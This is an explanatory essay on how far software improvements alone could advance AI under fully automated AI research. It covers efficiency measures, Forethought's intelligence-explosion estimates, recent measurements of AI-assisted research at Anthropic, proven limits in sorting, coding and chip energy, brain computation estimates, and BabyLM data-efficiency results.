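# How far software alone can improve AI, and whether rivals would meet at the limit

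## The software-only research loop and what efficiency means

AI progress comes from using more computing power, by buying more or better chips, and from improving the software that turns computing power into a working AI system. In a software-only research loop, AI systems would take over the software research while the stock of chips stayed the same. This is a thought experiment, since no company has an AI that can replace all its researchers, and companies keep buying chips. But it isolates the part of AI progress that needs no new factories and could therefore go fastest.

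In a software-only research loop, a company would have an AI system that can do what its researchers do: propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. The company would run many copies of the system to find software improvements, then use those improvements to build its next AI system. The new system would be a better researcher, or would need less computing power, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Its copies would then look for further improvements.

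Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, analysed the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The analysis starts from fully automated AI research, with systems that can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and reserves the term "software intelligence explosion" for a loop in which progress keeps accelerating. Each round of improvement helps with the next, but discoveries get harder because the easiest come first. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. The analysis holds chips fixed, although Forethought does not expect them to be. This makes it harder to argue for an explosion, since any growth in hardware would only add to the pace.

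### Counting computation

Researchers measure the computation that goes into an AI system in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that researchers write them in powers of ten. For example, 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e26 is two orders of magnitude larger than 1e24, or 100 times as large.

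A training run is the process that makes a model. The model begins as a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose starting values produce nothing useful. Computers pass data through it, usually text at first, compare its outputs with the data, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model, and every answer takes more computation.

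Larger training runs make more capable models, a pattern known as scaling. Forethought gives the example of two language models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-2 mostly babbled while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. But returns diminish. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute improves capability by about the same amount, so going from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP takes ten times as much compute as going from 1e24 to 1e25, for about the same improvement. A company with a fixed stock of chips can give one run a larger share of them or let it go on for longer, but it soon exhausts these options, and then only better software will improve its models further.

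### Training efficiency, effective compute and inference efficiency

Training efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given capability. If one year's methods need 1e26 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the next year's need 1e25, training efficiency has risen tenfold. Because this measure compares computation at equal capability, it puts very different improvements, such as a new network design and a cleaner set of training texts, on a single scale.

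Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date. If the company that has just gained a factor of ten still uses 1e26 FLOP for its next run, its effective compute is 10 × 1e26 = 1e27 FLOP. The run takes the chips, electricity and time of a 1e26 run but produces a model that would have needed 1e27 FLOP with the old methods. Forethought concludes that many proposals for governing AI, such as safety tests for systems trained above a certain number of FLOP, rely on measures of computing power that rapid software progress would soon make outdated.

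MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. Including the improvements that developers make after the main training run, they put the growth closer to ten million times. Much of that growth came from more and better chips. To match it, a software-only loop would have to get all of its growth from software.

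The definition fits some improvements less well than others. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in the field, illustrates it with a curve of capability against training compute, which better software shifts towards less compute. The size of that shift can vary along the curve. Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so a "tenfold" gain may hold only near the run size where it was measured. Other improvements are hard to express as compute savings at all. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative dialogue. To express that change as effective compute, one would have to know how much larger a training run would have matched it without the modification. Forethought concedes that such capability gains are particularly hard to quantify.

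Inference efficiency is how little computation a finished model needs to do a given task. A company may learn to run a model on a tenth of the FLOP without changing how much compute it took to train, and it may reduce training compute without reducing the compute needed to run the model. Most published measurements are of training efficiency, and they suggest it improves severalfold each year. Forethought expects the compute needed to run language models to fall at a roughly similar rate.

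### Three ways to spend a gain

When software gets ten times more efficient, a company can choose to train the same system with 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26. Forethought interprets the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a case of this. Using less compute per model is especially useful in a research loop, because the fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run in parallel, and each new generation of model may take months to train. Forethought regards these as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Part of its answer is that efficiency gains ease both, since experiments need less compute and training runs take less time.

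The company can also keep spending 1e26 FLOP and get a more capable model, the one that used to require 1e27.

The company can instead run more copies, and inference efficiency matters most for this. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI researcher needs 1e15 FLOP per second and the company sets aside chips that deliver 1e20 FLOP per second. It can then run 100,000 researchers at once. If inference becomes ten times more efficient, it can run a million on the same chips, or keep the 100,000 and let each do ten times as much thinking.

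These uses compete. A more capable model is often larger and so needs more computation for each answer, which means a company that puts its whole gain into capability may end up running fewer copies. It is also unclear which mix would speed up research most. A million AI researchers of ordinary ability might get less done than a thousand exceptional ones if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

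### What counts as software

The word "software" has a wide meaning in this debate. Forethought includes basically everything apart from raw hardware: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the data and the techniques for getting good data, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, the wording of prompts, and the "scaffolding", or programs that chain several models together or let a model use tools such as a web browser. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations made after the main training run often matched the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute within a particular domain, and occasionally a hundredfold increase.

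Data may matter more than algorithms. An Epoch AI analysis compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If software efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have improved about a million times in between, but the two designs look too similar for changes in architecture to explain such a gain. The analysis presents better data and gains that depend on scale as plausible explanations, though it leaves doubt about whether the numbers add up for either. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows what data can do. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. BERT had to be trained first, so only developers who have the larger model or access to its outputs can save compute this way.

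This means that AI researchers in the loop would need to supply good data as well as good ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments where models learn tasks. If much recent progress depends on that spending, the loop can keep up the pace only if AI systems can make the data and environments themselves.

### How much AI research AI already does

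AI systems already carry out a good deal of the research at the companies that build them, under human direction. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's share in its own AI research. As Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, at which an AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution and deploys it with no human in the loop. Anthropic placed 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February; at AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% stood at AL3 or higher, AL3 being close collaboration, and none at AL5, which is the level that fully automated research would require throughout. OpenAI has set itself the goal of an AI researcher by March 2028 and claims to be "making strong progress", according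 to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The best outside evidence on whether this work speeds up progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found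 most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expects to build, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and it had judged the day before, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

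Anthropic staff who use its best internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while the company as a whole moves perhaps twice as fast. The staff may well be overestimating, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If they are anywhere near right, something besides researchers' working time limits the pace, such as the supply of chips for experiments or the time people need to review the AI's output. Nobody has yet observed a software-only loop, and this doubling did not happen on fixed hardware. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

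### Why a ceiling matters

Software efficiency has a ceiling, because training a model to a given capability must take some minimum amount of computation. Once developers reach that minimum, no better method can reduce the computation further.

How far a software-only loop could run depends on how far away the ceiling is when AI research becomes fully automated. If the ceiling is two orders of magnitude away, the loop ends after a much smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, however many AI researchers a company has at work. If it is eight orders away, software alone could supply more than another step of that size, starting from systems that can already do the work of human experts. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows what a further factor of a million would bring at that level.

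The ceiling also affects whether one developer could stay ahead of the others. Imagine two companies with equal chips. Since the start of the loop, the leader has made its software 10,000 times more efficient and the follower 100 times. While both are far below the ceiling, the leader's better AI researchers may widen the gap. But if the ceiling is at 100,000 times, the leader has a factor of ten left to gain and the follower a factor of a thousand, and if both get there, their software is equally efficient. Copying could help the follower catch up sooner. Epoch AI observes that when many developers can easily replicate an innovation, a second laboratory catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough. The example assumes that both companies face the same ceiling, and it leaves open how long the follower would take to reach it and what the leader could do with its better AI in the meantime.

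## What a limit on efficiency is

In the example of the two companies, the ceiling was a single number, 100,000 times the starting efficiency. One number would not fully describe a real ceiling, because developers can use a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model with less compute or to train a better model, and the room for improvement may differ between the two.

### Downward and upward ceilings

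The downward ceiling is the least computation with which any possible software could train a model to a fixed capability. The upward ceiling is the highest capability that any possible software could produce from a fixed amount of training computation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) introduces the idea of "effective limits" with the downward example that nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator, but its numerical estimates are of the upward ceiling.

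Capability has no natural unit, so Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) expresses the upward ceiling in FLOP too, using effective compute. This is the amount of computation present software would need to match what the best possible software gets from a given run. The paper estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, which means present software would need about a trillion times as much computation to match a model trained with the best possible software.

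A made-up example shows how the two distances can differ. Suppose we could measure capability in steps, and present software and the best possible software were equally capable at 1e22 FLOP. With each tenfold increase in computation from there, present software gains one step and the best possible software gains two.

| Training compute | Present software | Best possible software |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | step 0 | step 0 |
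| 1e25 FLOP | step 3 | step 6 |
| 1e28 FLOP | step 6 | step 12 |
| 1e34 FLOP | step 12 | step 24 |

A company that trains with 1e28 FLOP now reaches step 6. The best software would get there with 1e25 FLOP, so the company can cut its computation by at most three orders of magnitude. If it keeps using 1e28 FLOP, the best software would take it to step 12, which present software would reach only with 1e34 FLOP. That gain is equivalent to six orders of magnitude more computation, compared with the three the company could save by staying at step 6. The two numbers would be equal only if the best software saved the same factor at every size of run, and some known improvements already save more in larger runs.

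Forethought separates the two because computation cannot shrink forever. It thinks the downward distance may be much smaller, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses for one pass through its network. That example gives only a loose lower bound. Asterisk magazine reported outside estimates in 2023 that GPT-4 has between 400 billion and 1 trillion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter, one pass for a single word fragment takes about 1e12 FLOP. Human lifetime learning, the computation a brain does while a person grows up and becomes an expert, is usually estimated at about 1e24 FLOP. The real minimum could therefore be many orders of magnitude below the brain's figure and still be far above Forethought's example.

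A better reason for caution appears if the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is misread as a cut in the compute needed to train the same system. Forethought starts from a future system trained with 1e29 FLOP. Twelve orders of magnitude less is 1e17 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip, at about 1e15 FLOP per second, would perform in under two minutes. It is hard to believe that anyone could train an expert-level AI from scratch that quickly on one chip.

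The upward reading is easier to believe, but it depends on a comparison that nobody can make. Twelve orders of magnitude above 1e29 FLOP is 1e41 FLOP, and no one will ever run present methods at that size. If those methods stopped improving before then, perhaps because they ran out of useful data, no amount of computation would let them match the best software, and the ratio would be undefined. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has in recent years. It concedes that this may be too aggressive, because developers may have to use a lot of computation to generate good data, and also that new methods might scale better than the old ones.

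The yearly gains that researchers measure are mostly downward. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind them could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Dividing an upward distance by a downward rate gives a sensible number of years only if the two kinds of gain occur together.

Both ceilings matter to a software-only loop. Developers care more about the upward one. Forethought observes that they were much more excited by gains like the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by a cheaper model of the same quality. But the loop also involves retraining models, and with a fixed set of chips, a training run gets shorter only if it uses less computation. If the downward ceiling is close, training runs will soon stop getting shorter, even while the models they produce keep improving.

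Either definition also needs a rule about which earlier computation to count. Without one, the minimum would be zero, because a developer who already has a finished model can copy its parameters and do no training. Distillation is a partial case of this, since the small model inherits what the large one has learned. A meaningful minimum therefore has to include the computation that went into any teacher model and any machine-made data. The thinking that people did to produce human-written training data is usually left out.

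### What a proven ceiling looks like

Computer science has some exact limits, and sorting is a simple example. Suppose a program has to put 1,000 items in order and can only compare two items at a time to see which comes first. The items could start in any of 1000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), a number with 2,568 digits. Each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Narrowing 1000! orders down to one takes about 8,529.4 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 1000!), so no such program can guarantee a sorted list with fewer than 8,530 comparisons.

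Sorting 1,000 items by checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then combines them, never needs more than 8,977, and a more intricate method called merge insertion never needs more than 8,641. Switching from checking every pair to merge sort cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 55, but similar gains can't follow, because no method can reduce merge sort's worst case by more than about 5%.

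The limit holds only for methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are four-digit numbers, a program can sort them without comparing any two. It drops them into ten bins by their last digit, collects them in order, and repeats with each remaining digit, moving left. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof counts only comparisons. A limit on efficiency therefore depends on how the task and the counted operations are defined.

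Communication has a similar limit, which took much longer to reach. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. A line that randomly flips 11% of the bits sent through it has a capacity of half a bit for every bit sent, so delivering 1,000 bits reliably takes about 2,000. The obvious remedy is to send each bit three times and let the receiver take the majority, but this uses 3,000 bits and still gets about 3% of the message wrong.

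Shannon showed how good a code could be but did not provide a practical code that good. Costello and Forney, in *Channel Coding*, describe the search for one as the field's central objective for the next half century. Algebraic codes dominated the first couple of decades but turned out to be the wrong approach. Turbo codes and low-density parity-check codes, which finally came close to the limit, came from work closer to Shannon's own approach, which used codes chosen at random. According to *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015), researchers later proved that another family, polar codes, achieves the limit with little computation on a class of channels that includes the line above.

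For fifty years, engineers could measure how far their best code fell short of the limit. AI researchers have no such figure, so a slowdown is hard to interpret. An analysis of algorithms in general, which Forethought cites, found that close to half of the classes it covered had basically no efficiency gains on very large problems over several decades. Some of those methods may have been near their limits from the start, while others may only have needed a better idea, as coding did in its algebraic period.

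Nobody has proved a limit of this kind for intelligence. A noisy channel and a sorted list can be defined exactly, but we have no exact description of what an expert researcher does from which to derive a minimum. Theorists have proved lower bounds for some narrow learning problems and for attention, an operation that today's language models depend on, but these apply only to particular tasks or methods. For sorting, a proof shows that at least 8,530 comparisons are necessary, and a known method needs at most 8,641. For expert ability, we have at best an estimate of how much computation is enough. If a brain reaches that ability with about 1e24 FLOP, and if a chip could do the same with the same number of operations, then 1e24 FLOP is enough, but we don't know how much less would also be enough.

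### Landauer's principle and the limit on chips

Physics sets a calculable limit on the efficiency of chips. Under Landauer's principle (1961), erasing one bit of information must release at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most roughly 3e20 bits.

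Ordinary computing erases bits constantly. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a processor, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard as much as one bit per gate in each clock cycle.

Forethought turns this into a limit on FLOP per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and produces one output, so it erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a little more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. Dividing 3e20 erasures per joule by 10 erasures per FLOP gives 3e19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 1e13, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023)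 gives a similar figure for today's chips. It puts the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (1.5e-13 joules), which works out to about 7e12 FLOP per joule.

Current chip designs will probably reach their own limits long before that. The Landauer calculation counts only the energy used to erase bits, but real chips use much of their energy in other ways. In the figures that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu collect, sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a whole 16-bit operation, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Asterisk describes a further problem with shrinking transistors. Smaller ones need less energy to switch, and once that energy is close to the energy of random thermal motion, they turn on and off by themselves. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind have room for about a 200-fold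 improvement, a little over two orders of magnitude.

None of this limits algorithms. The energy a training run uses is the number of FLOP it needs divided by the number of FLOP the chips perform per joule, and Landauer's principle limits only the FLOP per joule. A run of 1e26 FLOP on chips that perform 1e13 FLOP per joule uses 1e13 joules, or about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. If researchers find a method that needs only 1e25 FLOP, the same chips use a tenth of the energy but are no closer to Landauer's limit. Chips at the limit could do the original run with less than one kilowatt-hour, but the algorithm could still be very wasteful. Similarly, a brain's energy efficiency is weak evidence of how good its way of learning is.

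A software-only loop runs on the same chips throughout, so it can't gain any of these 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought counts them separately and adds them to the software gains only when it considers a wider loop in which AI also designs better chips.

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so it would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. For example, a gate that takes in two bits and puts out the first bit, together with a bit showing whether the two were equal, loses no information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes such logic, run on circuits that recover their energy instead of turning it into heat, as the only way past the limit. Forethought accepts that reversible computing could raise the ceiling on chips, by an amount it does not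 estimate. But it would take new hardware, and nobody has shown that such machines are practical on a large scale. Sorting with bins gets round the sorting limit in much the same way, by avoiding the comparisons that the limit counts.

### Why some ceiling must exist on fixed hardware

In Forethought's analysis of the loop, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software improvements must eventually reach some limit, because fixed hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms. This sets a fundamental limit on how intelligent an AI system on that hardware could be.

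A set of 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each holds 6.4e16 bits. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so the memory can be in 2 to the power of 6.4e16 different states. It can hold no more programs than that, even counting every setting of a model's parameters as a separate program. Because the number of possible programs is finite, any test of capability with a time limit has a highest score that no software on those chips can beat.

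If a capability can be reached at all, there is a smallest amount of computation that is enough to reach it. Computation is counted in whole operations, and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member.

Neither argument indicates where the ceiling is. The number of possible programs in the example has about 19 quadrillion digits, so nobody could ever search through them. The reasoning would be just as valid if the best program were 1% better than today's or a trillion times better, and it applies equally to the chip in a pocket calculator. The proof about sorting also counts possibilities, but it connects them to the work a program must do. There are 1000! orders to tell apart, and each comparison can at best halve the number still possible. No one has a similar link between the number of programs and what the best of them could do.

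The best program may also differ from one test to the next. A program that gets the top score in mathematics might do badly at running experiments if both abilities compete for the same memory. In that case, each ability has its own upward ceiling, and a single figure in orders of magnitude summarizes them all.

Eth and Davidson describe "tremendous uncertainty" about how far the limits are above the first systems that can fully automate AI research, and they say other limits may be well below the one set by the number of programs. They also point out that hardware limits the speed of the loop as well as its end point, because signals take time to cross a machine and no improvement can take effect faster than the hardware can carry it out.

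Estimating how far AI is from the limit requires a comparison with a system that already learns to expert level and whose computation we can at least roughly count. The human brain is the only such system that was not built with the AI methods being assessed.

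## How much computation and data a human brain learns from

Forethought's estimates of the room left for software start from the figure of about 1e24 FLOP for a person to get from birth to expertise. A computer could probably match a brain with about 1e15 FLOP per second, and thirty years is about 1e9 seconds (946 million), which gives 1e24 when multiplied. Counting only waking hours, or stopping at age 20, lowers the number of seconds by about a third, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the FLOP per second.

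### How many operations a brain performs per second

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. It does not estimate the minimum needed. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to forecast when AI could match human abilities. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see how many would be enough for a new one.

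He gave most weight to a count of the signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, which send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across 1e14 to 1e15 connections, called synapses. An average neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, and each spike reaches all of its outgoing synapses. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second.

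The next step is to estimate how much computation each event takes. In the simplest model, a synapse has one number for its strength, and each arriving spike adds that number to a running total in the receiving neuron. That takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The same range allows between 100 and a million FLOP per second for computing whether each neuron fires, and the upper end covers models more detailed than he expects most computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He also expects the range to cover the changes by which a brain learns, though he is less sure of that. This uncertainty matters here because the estimate is meant to measure learning.

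The estimate therefore assumes only that a few FLOP are enough to imitate the effect of a synaptic event, not that the brain does arithmetic. It could be too low if neurons do much more with their inputs than the simple models assume. Carlsmith cites work that trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and imitating a whole brain this way could take around 1e21 FLOP per second. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and many of them seem to do the same job, so a computer might not have to imitate each one.

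Carlsmith's other methods don't depend on what a neuron does. One starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts an image into one of 1,000 categories with about 1e9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes about 1e10 FLOP per second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed what share of the brain does the same job and how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses are 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and 100 times the computation, which give 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

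| Method | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synaptic events and neuron models | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Image recognition, scaled up | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Communication between cells, compared with supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |
| Landauer's limit at the brain's 20 watts, for 8-bit FLOP | about 1e21 at most |

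The last row is not a strict limit on what a computer would need, because the brain may not erase bits the way a chip does. Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 1e21 is under 10%.

There are good reasons to be cautious about all of this. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he thinks the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole. Neuroscientists mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but when Carlsmith made his estimate, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. His estimate also covers only arithmetic. It assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but in AI, memory and data transfer speed are often what limit a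 machine.

### The gap between AI training and human learning

In what it calls a toy calculation, Forethought assumes that the first system able to fully automate AI research will take 1e28 FLOP to train and will match a human expert while running on as much computation as a brain. A person reaches expert level with 1e24 FLOP, so the AI's training is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, less efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought widens the range to between two and six orders of magnitude.

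Carlsmith's range uses up that whole allowance by itself:

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Computation over a human lifetime of learning | Gap to a 1e28 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 FLOP | 6 orders of magnitude |
| 1e15 | 1e24 FLOP | 4 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 FLOP | 2 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 FLOP | none: the AI is 100 times more efficient |

If the training run could also be ten times larger or smaller than 1e28, the gap ranges from one to seven orders of magnitude. In the last row, the comparison with the brain gives no evidence that software has any room left to improve. Carlsmith's probabilities make that case unlikely but not negligible.

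The companion note on physical limits uses a different training run and gets a gap of five. Forethought assumed that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which put GPT-6 at 1e29 FLOP. That extrapolation dates from March 2025, so it isn't evidence of how much computation OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, released a year and a half later. Forethought also assumed that each GPT-6 computation would be as useful as a human one.

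That assumption of equal running compute matters because developers can trade training against running. If they use more computation in training, they can often get a smaller model that does the same work with less computation per answer. Suppose the AI expert turned out to run on 1e14 FLOP per second, a tenth of the brain's rate. Then part of the extra training went into reducing the computation needed to run it, and the gap of four overstates how wasteful the training was. If the expert needed 1e16, the gap would understate it.

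Forethought's own assumptions are at least consistent with each other. It imagines 30,000 AI researchers who each think 30 times as fast as a person, which is the work of 900,000 people. If doing one person's work takes 1e15 FLOP per second, this workforce needs 9e20 FLOP per second. A training run of 1e28 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 1.2e21, so a company with enough chips for the run would have about enough to run the workforce afterwards. Judging by present models, the workforce might need less computation than this. On outside estimates of GPT-4's size, it uses about 1e12 FLOP per word fragment, so writing ten fragments a second, which is faster than people talk, takes 1e13 FLOP per second. But GPT-4 is no substitute for an expert, and newer models produce long stretches of hidden reasoning before they answer.

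An AI trained on much of the world's text knows machine learning, law, medicine and dozens of languages, while a human expert has usually mastered one field. The company also trains its model once and copies it. Spread over 900,000 workers, 1e28 FLOP comes to about 1e22 each, a hundredth of what a person uses. Neither breadth nor copying reduces the computation needed to produce the first expert, which is what training efficiency measures. But the AI's breadth suggests that a narrower one could be trained with less, so some of the gap of four orders of magnitude may come from breadth rather than inefficient training.

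Forethought's use of the gap has a further problem. The comparison holds capability at expert level and measures how much less computation a person needs to reach it, which is a downward distance. Forethought then adds this to its estimate of the room above the brain, which it treats as an upward distance. The sum works only if a learner as efficient as a brain, given 1e28 FLOP, would reach a level that present methods need 1e32 FLOP to reach. Nobody can check this on people, because a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would take about 300,000 years to use 1e28 FLOP.

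### Words, tokens and the senses

People also learn from far fewer words than models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* estimates that a child needs under 100 million words, and that large language models need three or four orders of magnitude more. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes current models as learning from trillions of words, which makes the difference at least four orders of magnitude. Part of the apparent gap arises because developers count tokens, the fragments into which software splits text, and one word can be several tokens.

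Becoming an expert takes more words than learning to talk, but the total is still well under a billion. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for ten years reads about 440 million words, in addition to everything they heard as a child.

AI may need more computation than a brain to learn largely because it needs more data. Forethought counts a human lifetime of learning as about 1e9 data points, one for each second of thirty years, so the brain uses 1e15 FLOP on each. If the 1e28 FLOP run reads ten trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, it also uses 1e15 FLOP on each, but it needs 10,000 times as many data points. Methods that learned as much from each token as a person learns each second would then close the whole gap in computation. A different token count would change how much of that gap comes from data.

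One data point per second is a convention, though, and it leaves out nearly everything that reaches a person through the senses. The optic nerve of one eye has roughly a million fibres. If each fired only once a second, the eye would send the brain about 1e15 spikes in thirty years. If each spike counts as a data point, the person has had a hundred times as many data points as the machine had tokens in the example.

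I would not put much weight on that count. Neighbouring fibres carry mostly the same signal, and a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so the spikes carry far less new information than their number suggests. People born blind also learn to talk, and some become scientists, so a person can learn without vision, the largest of these streams. The senses may help a child learn what words mean from less data, because the child hears "cup" while holding one and can drop it to see what happens.

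Experiments with images have not settled the matter. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a track where models learned from 100 million words and 2.9 million pictures. The only entry averaged 49.0 on the language tests, while the best model that learned from text alone scored 63.0. The organisers suspect that the results suffered because they had to supply the images as the output of a separate vision model.

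### Models that learn from a child's share of text

BabyLM is the most direct attempt to find out whether software can learn from as little language as a person does. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced its fourth edition. Teams train language models from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track, and the organisers compare the results on the same tests. The standard 100-million-word collection resembles what a child might hear and read. Charpentier and colleagues list 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles, with the rest mostly from a simplified Wikipedia and recorded conversation. Since 2025 the organisers have let a model go over its text only about ten times, because children do not hear the same sentence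 dozens of times and because groups with more computing power had been gaining from extra passes.

Models can learn grammar from this much text. The BLiMP test pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. In 2025 some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. On GLUE, a set of reading tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored below both Llama and people. On a test of elementary world knowledge, they did little better than guessing.

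The models also did not reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from what is in the prompt. The GLUE tests require further training on each task. The organisers looked into putting the questions in a prompt instead, without worked examples, but concluded that the models had seen too little text for this to work reliably. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanisms behind in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the Strict allowance.

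Progress has been uneven. In the 2025 Strict track, no entry matched a baseline that was built on the previous year's winner and averaged 63.0 on the language tests. The winning entry averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the best entry beat its baseline, 58.3 to 57.3.

The 2026 leaderboard, to which teams submit their own results, shows much the same. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Strict-Small scores as of 8 September. The ten models it compares, including two of its own, scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. On entity tracking, which tests whether a model knows what is in a box after things have been moved around, they scored 17% to 29%. The 2025 version offered five possible answers, so guessing would have given 20%. On everyday physical reasoning they scored 36 to 41, against 37.5 for guessing. More text does help with grammar.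 *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score in May among models in the 2026 edition trained on about 100 million words.

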